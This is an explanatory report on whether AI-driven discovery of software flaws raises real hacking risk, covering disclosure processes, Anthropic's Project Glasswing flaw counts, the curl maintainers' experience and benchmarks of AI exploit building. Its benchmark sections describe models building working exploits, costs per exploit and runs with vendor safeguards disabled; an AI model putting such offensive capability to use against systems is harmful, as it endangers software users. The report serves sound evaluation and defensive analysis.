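# Does AI discovery of software flaws raise the real risk of hacking?

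## What stands between a software flaw and a real attack?

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that someone could use to make the program do what its owner does not allow. NIST, the US standards institute, similarly defines it as an error in software that permits or causes unintended behaviour. Large programs contain many such mistakes, and people have hunted for them for decades, some to repair them and others to break into computers. Since about 2024, both groups have had AI systems to help.

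In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations its strongest models to find flaws in important software. About six weeks later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. However, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found from records going back to 2024 that attackers use only about 1% of flaws within two or three months of publication. Specialists disagree about which of these numbers is the better guide to the danger, and much of the disagreement is about what happens to a flaw after somebody finds it.

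Suppose a patient logs in to an online booking system for medical clinics, opens her appointment and sees that the web address ends in 1041. She changes it to 1042, and the page shows a stranger's appointment. The programmer made the system check that visitors had logged in, but forgot to make it check whose records they were asking for. The patient didn't have to guess a password, and because nothing crashed, the mistake could have gone unnoticed for years.

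### One flaw, from discovery to attack

Suppose thousands of clinics run this imaginary system, and a researcher with an AI tool notices the missing check. The researcher has only a finding, which nobody else has confirmed. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of flaws, lists the phases that should follow discovery: reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. The order varies a little in practice, because careful finders do some validation before they report.

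A finding is confirmed when a second person reproduces the problem, and one that proves real is called a true positive. For flaws in open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read and reuse), Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the problem, reassesses its severity, checks for an existing fix and then writes to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. Maintainers were already receiving many poor AI-written reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down even its good ones.

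The severity rating measures how much harm a flaw could do if someone exploited it. The usual scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In its current versions, a score below 4 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and 9.0 or more is critical. Under version 3.1, the booking flaw would probably score 6.5, a medium, because it exposes records but doesn't let an attacker alter them.

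Next, in coordinated disclosure, the finder privately reports the flaw to the software's maker and keeps it from the public until there is a fix or a deadline passes, often after 90 days. The report can go straight to the maker, through a coordinator, or through a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders for valid reports. If a patch (a correction to the program) comes out before the deadline, Anthropic holds back the details for about 45 more days so that users have time to install it.

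A published flaw usually gets a CVE, an entry with a public identifier in the international catalogue of known flaws. Large makers such as Microsoft and Google issue identifiers for flaws in their own products. Mosk notes that if a maker does not respond, a researcher can get an identifier from an independent issuer and publish anyway. Some makers fix flaws without announcing them, so the catalogue is missing even some flaws that people have found and fixed.

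The patch protects only clinics that have installed it. Once published, the booking flaw is an n-day, meaning it is public and patched but still open on every system without the patch. This can be its most dangerous stage, because an attacker can find the mistake by comparing the old code with the new. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, therefore call the patch "a roadmap to the bug", and they attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to n-days.

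To use the flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, a working way to turn it into an attack. Specialists call a flaw "exploited in the wild" once real attackers have used it. If they use it before a patch is public, the flaw is a zero-day, and even careful users have nothing to install. Mosk cites research in which such flaws stayed unpatched for a median of 9 days, and an average of 34, after someone detected the attack. Carlini and colleagues, however, use "zero-day" for any flaw that nobody had discovered before, so an announcement that a model has found thousands of zero-days in their sense does not imply that any were used in an attack.

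Catalogues of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) record flaws that attackers have used or tried to use. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps one, and the security firm VulnCheck keeps a larger one. For a listing, CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires a CVE identifier, reliable evidence that attackers have used the flaw, and a clear remedy for owners of affected systems. Failed attempts count, including attacks on a honeypot, a decoy computer that defenders set up to attract intruders. Scans for vulnerable machines do not count, nor does a researcher's demonstration code. A listing therefore shows that someone tried to exploit the flaw, but not that the attempt caused harm. Unlisted flaws may also have been exploited, since attacks can go unseen or unreported.

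Time to exploit, the time from a flaw's publication or its patch to the first evidence of its use in an attack, has the same weaknesses. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, traced the exploitation dates of 3,756 flaws to their origins. For 2,401 of them, the date was the day a catalogue listed the flaw, which can be long after the first attack. Only 875 dates came from a first detection by a honeypot or similar sensor. Other measures start or end at different events. The Zero Day Clock, a well-known chart, measures the time to the first public exploit code, not to an attack. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reproduces its result, a mean of 2.3 years for flaws published in 2018 and about three hours for those published in 2026. The latest averages are bound to look short, because nobody could yet have observed a two-year delay for a flaw published in 2026.

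### Why a severe flaw may never be used

NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." The score describes the damage an attack would do but doesn't estimate whether anyone will attempt one. A high score can also reflect missing information, because analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database assume the worst when a maker withholds details, and they give a flaw with no published details the maximum score of 10.

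Whether anyone bothers depends first on reach. A clinic that keeps its booking system on an internal network is out of range for a stranger on the internet, whatever the score. The exploit must also work reliably against systems with other defences in place. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview scan the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, several thousand times. The model found a number of memory errors that an outsider could trigger over a network, and could not turn any of them into a successful remote attack, because the kernel has further layers of protection. (It did better at attacks by someone who already had an account on the machine.)

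Attackers also need a reason to use a new flaw. A criminal who wants a ransom can already buy stolen passwords or use ready-made exploits for old flaws, so a new flaw has to be worth the effort of turning it into an attack. Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, sums up attackers' criteria in *AI Hype vs. Reality* as "reach, reliability, and return on investment". A flaw that exposes appointment records might interest a blackmailer, but probably not someone looking for a way into ten thousand company networks.

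Severity scores predict attacks poorly. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) examined 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025. It used their scores from 30 days after publication and found that 40 of the flaws entered CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws in the following 180 days. A defender who had time for only 5% of the flaws and started with the highest severity scores would have covered 5 of those 40, compared with about 2 by picking at random. Ranking by the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a daily estimate of the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days, would have covered 16. More than half of the 40 were on neither list. Part of the problem is that many flaws share the same severity score. Flaws scoring exactly 9.8 filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the severity list, and a tie-breaking rule decided which of them were included.

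The test leaves out 92 flaws from the 2025 group that were in the catalogue before day 30, which are the ones attackers reached fastest. For flaws from early 2026, severity came out ahead, 4 to 3, but with only 11 listed flaws in all, that difference could easily be chance. Severity does carry some information. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), which compared scoring systems on 600 flaws in Microsoft products, reports scores above 7 for 12 of the 13 flaws known to be exploited. Still, a high score alone is a poor reason to expect exploitation.

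A medium or low score does not guarantee safety either. Each flaw is rated separately, but attackers can combine them, using one to get in and another to gain control. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, argues that AI agents will make such chains easy enough to build that the practical difference between a severe flaw and a minor one will shrink. He runs Google's security products business and so has a commercial interest, but the argument does not depend on it. If he is right, ignoring low-scoring flaws will be less safe than it is now.

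### How language models search code

Before language models, two kinds of automatic tool did much of the searching for flaws. A rule-based scanner compares code with a list of patterns that programmers know to be dangerous. It is fast but misses any flaw that nobody has written a rule for. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and checks whether it crashes. Fuzzing has found many memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. Neither tool would be likely to catch the booking flaw, because the flaw is a missing line of code, which a generic rule can't match, and the program shows the wrong record without crashing.

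A language model can look for flaws by considering what the code is for. For example, it can recognise that a login page exists to keep strangers out, and so notice a path that lets them in. In the set-up that Carlini and colleagues describe, the model reads the source code, guesses where it might fail, and runs the program in an isolated environment to test the guess. It then either drops the guess or writes a report. Many copies work in parallel on different files, starting with those the model ranks as most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then judges whether each reported flaw is real and important. A thousand such runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw.

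Running the code matters as much as reading it. Mosk points to earlier studies in which models that only read code detected flaws poorly. Published successes lean towards memory errors because an automatic checker can confirm those almost perfectly. When Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 reports of such errors from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, all of them proved real. No comparable check exists for logic flaws like the booking one, where someone has to decide what the program was supposed to do. By Mosk's count, memory errors make up only about 17% of the CVEs published from January 2024 to September 2026, so a near-perfect record on them doesn't show that AI would be as accurate on the rest.

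### From Big Sleep to Mythos Preview

In October 2024 an AI agent called Big Sleep, a joint project of Google's security researchers and Google DeepMind, found a memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used real-world software. The team helped the agent by giving it recent changes to the code and asking it to look for related problems. Existing fuzzing had missed the flaw partly because the usual set-ups left out the affected component or tested an old version of it. The team then ran a fuzzer on the right target for 150 hours of processor time and found nothing. They still thought a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably do at least as well as their agent.

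In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, this one in released versions, before anyone could exploit it in the wild (*Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability*, The Hacker News, 2025). By early 2026 Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was regularly finding serious flaws but almost never managed to write a working exploit without help.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, could do both. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, called it a step up from earlier models in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anthropic withheld it from general release and gave it to the Glasswing partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability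 to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say the model's skill at exploitation was a primary reason for the restriction. They were most worried about its ability to join separate steps into a complete attack.

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the end, as happened with fuzzers, which also caused alarm when they were new. The researchers are less confident about the years before that happens.

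### Three questions in one

Whether AI discovery of software flaws raises the real risk of hacking depends on how many flaws defenders find, how many attackers find or exploit, and how much harm results, such as stolen records, ransoms and hospitals that cannot work. These three can change independently. CVE counts mainly reflect defenders' discoveries, and catalogues of exploited flaws mainly reflect attackers' activity, but neither measures harm. If a researcher finds and fixes a flaw in a clinic's booking software that no attacker would ever have noticed, the CVE count rises but patients are no safer. If the fix is public and a clinic ignores it, that clinic may be worse off than when nobody knew about the flaw. If criminals who used to buy stolen passwords switch to exploiting flaws because AI has made it cheaper, exploitation will rise even if they break into no more clinics than before.

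## How many serious flaws has AI found, and how many are real?

The answer depends on whether the count includes every flaw a model reports, only those that security firms have confirmed, or only those that the software's maintainers accept as serious. Most public numbers come from Anthropic, which has published several kinds of count, sometimes in the same announcement.

### The counts of early 2026

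In February 2026, two months before Project Glasswing began, Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries (Axios, *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, 2026). These libraries are collections of code that other programs reuse.

In May, Anthropic gave two much larger counts for Mythos Preview, one for its partners' software and one for open-source projects. About 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, an average of about 200 each. Anthropic also said several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. But the update leaves out how much code they searched, how many findings they discarded and who rated the severity. Large software makers evidently found a great deal to fix, but without those details outsiders cannot work out how often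 the model was right.

Two partners' results are more specific. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Its team considered the false alarm rate lower than that of human testers, though Anthropic gives no figure for either. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla's number is smaller than the others but more reliable, because the browser's maintainers accepted and fixed each flaw.

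Companies can also find many flaws without the restricted model. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning tool for companies, customers used the generally available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code.

Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model produced 23,019 findings and estimated that 6,202 of them were high or critical severity. By late May, people had checked 1,752 of those 6,202, with six outside security firms doing nearly all the checks. The reviewers judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and of high or critical severity.

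### What the estimate of 3,900 assumes

From these results, Anthropic projected that the scan had already found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. The projection multiplies all 6,202 findings by 62.4%, which gives about 3,870. This assumes that the 4,450 unchecked findings would prove to be high or critical flaws at the same rate as the 1,752 checked ones.

If the firms had drawn those 1,752 at random, sampling error would change the estimate by only about 140 either way. However, Anthropic does not describe the sample as random, and it says it puts the most severe findings first. The remaining reports will contain more mistakes if the firms began with the most convincing ones, but could contain fewer if they began with famous projects, whose code other people have searched for years.

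The projection also assumes that each confirmed finding is a separate flaw and that maintainers will accept the firms' severity ratings. Both assumptions later proved doubtful. The projection may be too low in one respect, because it leaves out the 16,817 findings that the model rated medium or low. Outside firms had raised 38 of 438 findings with those ratings to high or critical, according to a dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November.

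### Why the totals cannot be added together

In October, The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that Anthropic's count had jumped to at least 129,000 verified flaws from Project Glasswing between April and July. The company's open-source scans had added another 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of the combined total, about a quarter, had been rated high or critical so far.

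The rise from May is partly due to a larger group of partners, as Anthropic announced in June that it was adding about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so, CyberScoop reported. The severity figure also relies partly on a survey that only some partners answered, so Anthropic thinks the figure is too low and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Five times 33,000 would be 165,000 severe flaws, more than the 134,500 flaws of every severity that Anthropic had counted, so the estimate can be right only if many flaws are missing from that count. Those flaws may exist, but partners with more to report may also have been more likely to answer the survey, in which case multiplying their results would exaggerate the total.

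The November dashboard covers only Anthropic's open-source work. Its largest number, 37,966, is the total of distinct crashes and suspected flaws that Claude models had produced, before any checking. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers of 680 projects, 3,225 of them without an outside firm's review. Most reports already skipped that review in May. The dashboard text that Openwall (2026) reproduced at the time lists 1,596 vulnerabilities as "disclosed", meaning only that Anthropic had told the maintainers, and Anthropic said it had sent 1,129 reports unvetted.

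The main counts differ in what they include and in who had checked them:

| Published | Count | What it includes | Who had checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | more than 10,000 | high or critical flaws at about 50 partners | not stated |
| May 2026 | 23,019 | findings of all severities in open-source projects | nobody, in most cases |
| May 2026 | 1,094 | high or critical flaws from the same open-source scan | almost all by outside firms |
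| October 2026 | at least 129,000 | flaws of all severities from Glasswing, April to July | "verified", method not stated |
| November 2026 | 37,966 | findings of all severities in open-source projects | nobody, in most cases |
| November 2026 | 6,009 | real findings among the 37,966, including duplicates | outside firms |

Adding these rows would count many flaws twice. The 37,966 is a running total that already includes the 23,019 from May, and the partners' total for April to July covers the weeks when they found their first ten thousand. Adding would also mix flaws that a model reported but no one has checked with flaws that a person has reproduced. The partner and open-source totals may overlap too, because companies build their products from open-source libraries. Two partners who scan the same library could also each count the same flaw.

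### Duplicates, withdrawals and the 94.2% rate

Alongside the dashboard, Anthropic keeps a ledger, a public list of findings that it has reported or plans to report, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) overstates how much the ledger reveals when it describes these as findings that Anthropic has "made public". Until Anthropic has notified the maintainer, an entry consists of a date and a hash, a string of characters that a computer calculates from the details of the finding. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the company hasn't changed them. The name of the affected project appears only when the disclosure window closes.

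Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who wrote the article, noticed that Anthropic had marked many ledger entries as duplicates. He counts 1,654 in his text and 1,670 in a table. Anthropic's dashboard has no total to check these against, but the difference is too small to matter much. Garrity calculates a duplicate rate of 4.4% by dividing by all 37,966 findings, but most of those findings never reached the ledger, so Anthropic could not have marked them as duplicates there. Duplicates make up nearly 23% of the entries in the ledger.

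Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Garrity is therefore probably wrong to take the duplicates as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic was withholding them. For example, a model scanning the clinics' booking system might find the same missing check once when a patient views an appointment and again when she prints it, and report two flaws where a programmer would see one mistake.

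Almost all of the duplicates were marked between September and November, when the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600, so Anthropic had to lower its published total of findings reported to maintainers. Its count of direct reports also fell, so at least some of the duplicates had gone straight to maintainers, who presumably had to read about the same bug more than once. The 37,966 findings very likely contain more duplicates that nobody has looked for yet.

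Different finders sometimes discover the same flaw. In September Garrity counted 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck cites a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. AISLE, a company with its own AI tools for finding flaws, had discovered it and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. When Anthropic learns that a finding repeats a known issue, it can mark the entry as withdrawn. Garrity found 419 withdrawn entries, but not all are false alarms. Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details, because the edited version gets a new hash and a new place in the list.

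These definitions help explain Anthropic's 94.2% true-positive rate, the share of firm-reviewed findings that the firms confirmed (6,009 of 6,376). Garrity finds it odd that this rate rose from 90.8% in May while duplicates and withdrawals increased. But Anthropic counts duplicates as true positives, so marking more of them would not lower the rate. It also counts real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, such as those affecting code that an attacker can't normally reach.

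The rate is therefore good evidence that the faults the model reports are usually real. It is much weaker evidence of how many new flaws the model has found, or how many a maintainer would call vulnerabilities. It also covers only a sixth of the findings. Anthropic calls the number of true positives only one proxy for impact. It considers the number of patches, 629 at that point, more reliable, though patches are slow to arrive.

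### How severe are the confirmed flaws?

The outside firms mostly agree with Claude's severity ratings, at least on the November dashboard. Of the 1,868 findings rated by both, 88.0% received exactly the same rating. When Claude rated a finding "high" or "critical", the firm also chose one of those two levels 96% of the time. But the firms lowered 44% of Claude's "critical" ratings, mostly to "high".

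That is much closer agreement than in May, when only 69% of the real flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical kept one of those ratings after review. Selection may explain much of the difference, because the November comparison covers only findings in the ledger. Anthropic prioritizes severe findings, so those that a firm had downgraded were less likely to be in the ledger.

Maintainers rate fewer flaws as serious than Claude does. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic attributes this to project-specific rules that maintainers often apply and Claude does not see, so one maintainer may rate a flaw critical that another would rate low. This is plausible, because a maintainer knows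 which parts of a program outsiders can reach. Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree about severity.

The maintainers' ratings allow a rough correction to the May estimate of 3,900 serious flaws. Maintainers agreed with at most 56% of Claude's high or critical ratings (51.3 divided by 91.5). If 90.6% of the 6,202 findings are real, and maintainers would rate 56% of those high or critical, the scan found about 3,150 serious flaws, roughly a fifth fewer than the estimate. The true number could be lower, since a maintainer who rejects a report has no reason to publish a severity rating for it. But unless the unchecked findings are much less reliable than the checked ones, the scan found thousands of serious flaws.

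### The curl case

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, has described how such reports look to the people who receive them. Curl is a tool for transferring data over the internet, with more than twenty billion installations in phones, cars, servers and game consoles. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) writes that he accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation but never received it. Someone who already had access eventually scanned curl for him, and the report arrived on 6 May.

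The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities" in curl's 178,000 lines of code. Only the model had confirmed them. Stenberg and his colleagues on the security team spent some hours reviewing the list and concluded that one was a real vulnerability, which they rated low severity. Three of the others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and the fourth was an ordinary bug with no security consequences. The report also described about twenty bugs that the model had not classed as vulnerabilities. Stenberg found these well explained, with barely any false alarms.

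He concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing", and saw no evidence that it was noticeably better at finding problems than earlier tools. Over the previous eight to ten months, AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl and probably a dozen or more CVEs. He acknowledges that those tools came first and had the easier bugs to find, and that curl is only one project. Curl is also among the most thoroughly tested programs written in C. Mozilla still found 271 flaws in Firefox, which has had years of testing too, although a browser is a far larger program with more places where mistakes can go unnoticed.

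One scan doesn't find every flaw in a program. A community effort after the Mythos Preview result led to a curl release that fixed 18 flaws, four of medium severity and 14 of low severity, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. One of them had entered the code 25 years earlier, so it was already there when Mythos Preview searched.

In September, an Anthropic employee reported a serious flaw in curl, found with the company's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects. Curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours and rated it high severity, a level it had given to only two other published flaws since 2021. Stenberg calls it one of the worst in curl in a long time. In principle, a malicious server could have used it to run code on a computer that was uploading data to that server, but this required such demanding conditions that the team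 thought a crash much more likely.

Curl then enrolled in the service, and on 5 November an automated email delivered 45 vulnerability reports. Anthropic's analysis rated one medium and 44 low. VulnCheck's article, published four days later, used an interim tally in which curl had decided that 19 of 34 reports were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and left nine undecided. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the team's initial verdict on all 45. Five were low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 were just bugs and three were not bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

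The scanner's accuracy depends on what counts as "real". Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified an actual problem in the code, which is close to the rates on Anthropic's dashboard, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Stenberg describes the reports as high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

The 11% is a poor guide to the thousands of findings that Anthropic counts as high or critical, because Anthropic rated none of these 45 that highly. Curl had also recently raised its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities. Still, 80% of the batch were just bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in the year. Stenberg attributes much of the problem to models that try strange combinations of options no real application is likely to use and treat any unexpected result as a security flaw. He adds that human reporters also have trouble telling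 a bug from a vulnerability.

Although the Mythos scan yielded only one flaw, AI's total contribution to curl is large. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 188 CVEs published in its entire history up to May. Stenberg writes that hundreds of reports had come in over the last few months and that AI had played some part in every one. The invented reports that used to waste his team's time had practically disappeared since the spring. He now has the harder problem of handling a large number of mostly accurate reports.

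### What outsiders can check

Anthropic publishes totals instead of individual flaws because coordinated disclosure requires it to withhold the details for now. It argues that describing its partners' findings in full now would put users at risk, and it promises much more detail once the patches are widely in place. The concern is fair, but without the details the public has to take the largest numbers on trust.

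In June, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) objected to this in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He was glad that the project was finding flaws, but thought there was "something fishy about the data" and called it a big problem that Anthropic refused to release details and just said "trust us". He also flatly denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The missing data weaken his claim too, since a fair comparison would need the details Anthropic withheld.

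The ledger partly answers his objection, because each hash commits Anthropic to a specific claim that outsiders will be able to test later. But it doesn't help them judge today whether an undisclosed flaw is real, and it covers only the open-source work, so there is no such record for the 129,000 flaws from Glasswing. In September Garrity also found 82 CVEs in the main ledger but 70 in Anthropic's separate list of CVEs. For advisories on GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code, the corresponding numbers were 77 and 49. These mismatches are a reason not to rely on the exact totals, but they don't show that the flaws are imaginary.

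Garrity also keeps his own list, compiled from CVE records, published advisories, Linux kernel changes and the ledger. By November he could attribute 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026 to that point. VulnCheck sells information about exploited flaws, so it has some interest in showing that discoveries alone matter little. Anyone can look up the 442 flaws, so the count is a solid minimum. It is not a good estimate of the total, because it excludes flaws that are still secret or never received a CVE.

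### Are AI-found flaws more dangerous than others?

The number of flaws counted as serious depends on who rates them, so it helps to have one group rate AI's discoveries and everyone else's on the same scale. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) comes close to this by comparing published flaws that AI probably discovered with other published flaws. Half of the probable AI discoveries allowed remote code execution, compared with 26% of the other flaws. Remote code execution lets an attacker run programs of their choice on someone else's computer from a distance.

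*The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the group's risk ratings also differed. The group rated 39% of the AI-found flaws low risk and 58% medium, compared with 69% low and 28% medium for the others. A smaller share of AI's discoveries were therefore trivial. But only about 3% of the flaws in each set were rated above medium, so the comparison provides no evidence that AI finds a larger share of the most serious flaws. Google's analysts evidently did not consider remote code execution enough for a high rating. They use their own scale instead of CVSS, which is one reason their 3% can't be compared with the quarter of Glasswing's verified flaws that Anthropic counts as high or critical.

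*AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google attributes the pattern largely to the choice of targets. Researchers tend to set AI agents to work on critical infrastructure instead of running broad scans, and a flaw in such software is more likely to give an attacker control of a machine. AI's tendency to find memory errors may also contribute, since many of them can lead to code execution. People and models would have to search the same code to separate the effect of the tool from that of the target. Curl does not provide that controlled comparison, but most of what AI found there, in code that many others had already searched, was minor.

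The comparison also depends on knowing which flaws AI found. CVE records have no standard label for this, so Google could identify only the likely cases, and it acknowledges that public data undercount them. Finders may be more likely to mention AI in an advisory when the flaw is impressive, which would make AI-found flaws look more dangerous than they are. Cloud companies also often repair AI-found flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE, so the comparison omits them.

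## Can AI systems turn flaws into working attacks?

AI models can now build working exploits for a substantial minority of the flaws that researchers give them, and the strongest models can take over small simulated networks without human help. There is much less evidence about how well they do against networks whose owners are watching for attacks.

To attack through a new flaw, someone must be able to find it, build an exploit for it and carry out the rest of the intrusion. In the clinics' booking system, exploiting the flaw is hardly more difficult than finding it, because anyone who notices the missing check can use it. But the exploit yields only appointment records. A criminal who wants to lock a clinic's computers and demand a ransom would still need a way onto the clinic's network.

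Exploiting a memory error is usually harder than showing that it exists. A model can show that it exists by crashing the program, but to exploit it, the model has to make the program do something specific, and modern systems have defences against that. Even a reliable exploit may give an attacker control of only one program on one machine. The attacker then has to learn what else is on the network, obtain more passwords and reach the valuable machines without being noticed. None of those steps requires a new flaw, so a model could be good at intrusions but mediocre at finding flaws.

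In practice, AI systems' abilities to find flaws and to exploit them don't always improve together. Anthropic found in testing that Claude Opus 5 had improved at identifying flaws but was "substantially behind" the restricted Mythos 5 at exploiting them. The research group Epoch AI sees a clear jump in exploit building with Mythos Preview, but a less certain gain in finding flaws.

### Tests of finding flaws

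CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, is the best-known test of the first ability. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes it as a set of 1,507 known flaws in 188 projects, in which a model succeeds mainly by producing an input that crashes the program. The model normally starts with a description of the flaw, so it has to reproduce a problem someone else found. The Berkeley researchers also had models look for new flaws. According to NYU's *AI agents are getting better at writing code*, the early systems found 17 new bugs, 15 of them previously unknown, but only about 2% of the flaws overall.

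Those early scores are now outdated. Anthropic did not include CyberGym in the five tests it reported for Opus 5, possibly because strong models had become too good at it. Epoch AI found that scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which hid real differences between the models.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the model scored 89.6% on a newer test called CVE Rediscovery, up from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. The test uses flaws already in the public catalogue, so a model might do well partly because it read about some of them in training. The verdicts of maintainers such as Mozilla and curl on new findings are better evidence of discovery than either benchmark.

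### Tests of building exploits

Two benchmarks published in May 2026 measure how well AI systems build exploits. Anthropic worked with the researchers behind both because no public test had been hard enough to measure Mythos Preview.

The larger benchmark, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), contains 898 tasks built from real flaws in ordinary programs, in the Linux kernel and in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. Within two hours, it must run code on the target with privileges it should not have and prove this by retrieving a secret stored out of its reach. A second AI system then reads the record of the attempt and rejects it if the model used a different flaw. A real attacker could use any flaw that worked, so the scoring is stricter than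 real life in this respect.

The numbers below come from runs with the standard defences off and the AI companies' own safeguards disabled:

| Model | Ordinary programs (of 520) | V8 (of 185) | Linux kernel (of 193) | All tasks (of 898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 (17%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 (13%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 (2%) |

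In tests by Wang and colleagues, even the best model failed on more than four-fifths of the tasks with the standard defences off, although every flaw was real and the model had a way to trigger it. Success rates fell substantially with the defences on, but not to zero.

However, failed attempts cost little. Wang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.5 used about $35 of computing per task, including failures. Dividing the total by its 120 successes gives about $260 per working exploit. The same calculation gives about $420 for GPT-5.4. An attacker with a long list of known flaws could therefore afford to let a model fail on most of them, at least while the attempts run on the attacker's own copies of the software.

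Lee and Brumley's benchmark, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in exploiting each flaw, through 16 steps from running the faulty line of code to running any code the attacker chooses. Software checks each step automatically, so a model cannot pass by claiming to have succeeded. All 41 flaws are in V8, which runs with every defence its users normally have. The model sees the patch but gets no input that triggers the flaw, like an attacker studying a newly published fix.

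In May, the publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and caused crashes but seldom got much further. GPT-5.5 was the only one to run code of its own choice, and it did so through just one flaw, while working inside OpenAI's coding tool. Mythos Preview did it for 18 of the 41 flaws (44%) without such a tool. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each of these flaws, which gives some idea of how difficult the work is for people. Still, an attacker who can run code in V8 does not yet control the computer, because Chrome keeps V8 in a process with few privileges.

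Mythos Preview succeeded on only 21% of the V8 tasks in ExploitGym, even with the defences off. ExploitGym and ExploitBench use different flaws and time limits, and access to the patch may have helped the model a great deal in ExploitBench. Neither benchmark's result is a good estimate of the chance that a model can exploit the next flaw it finds.

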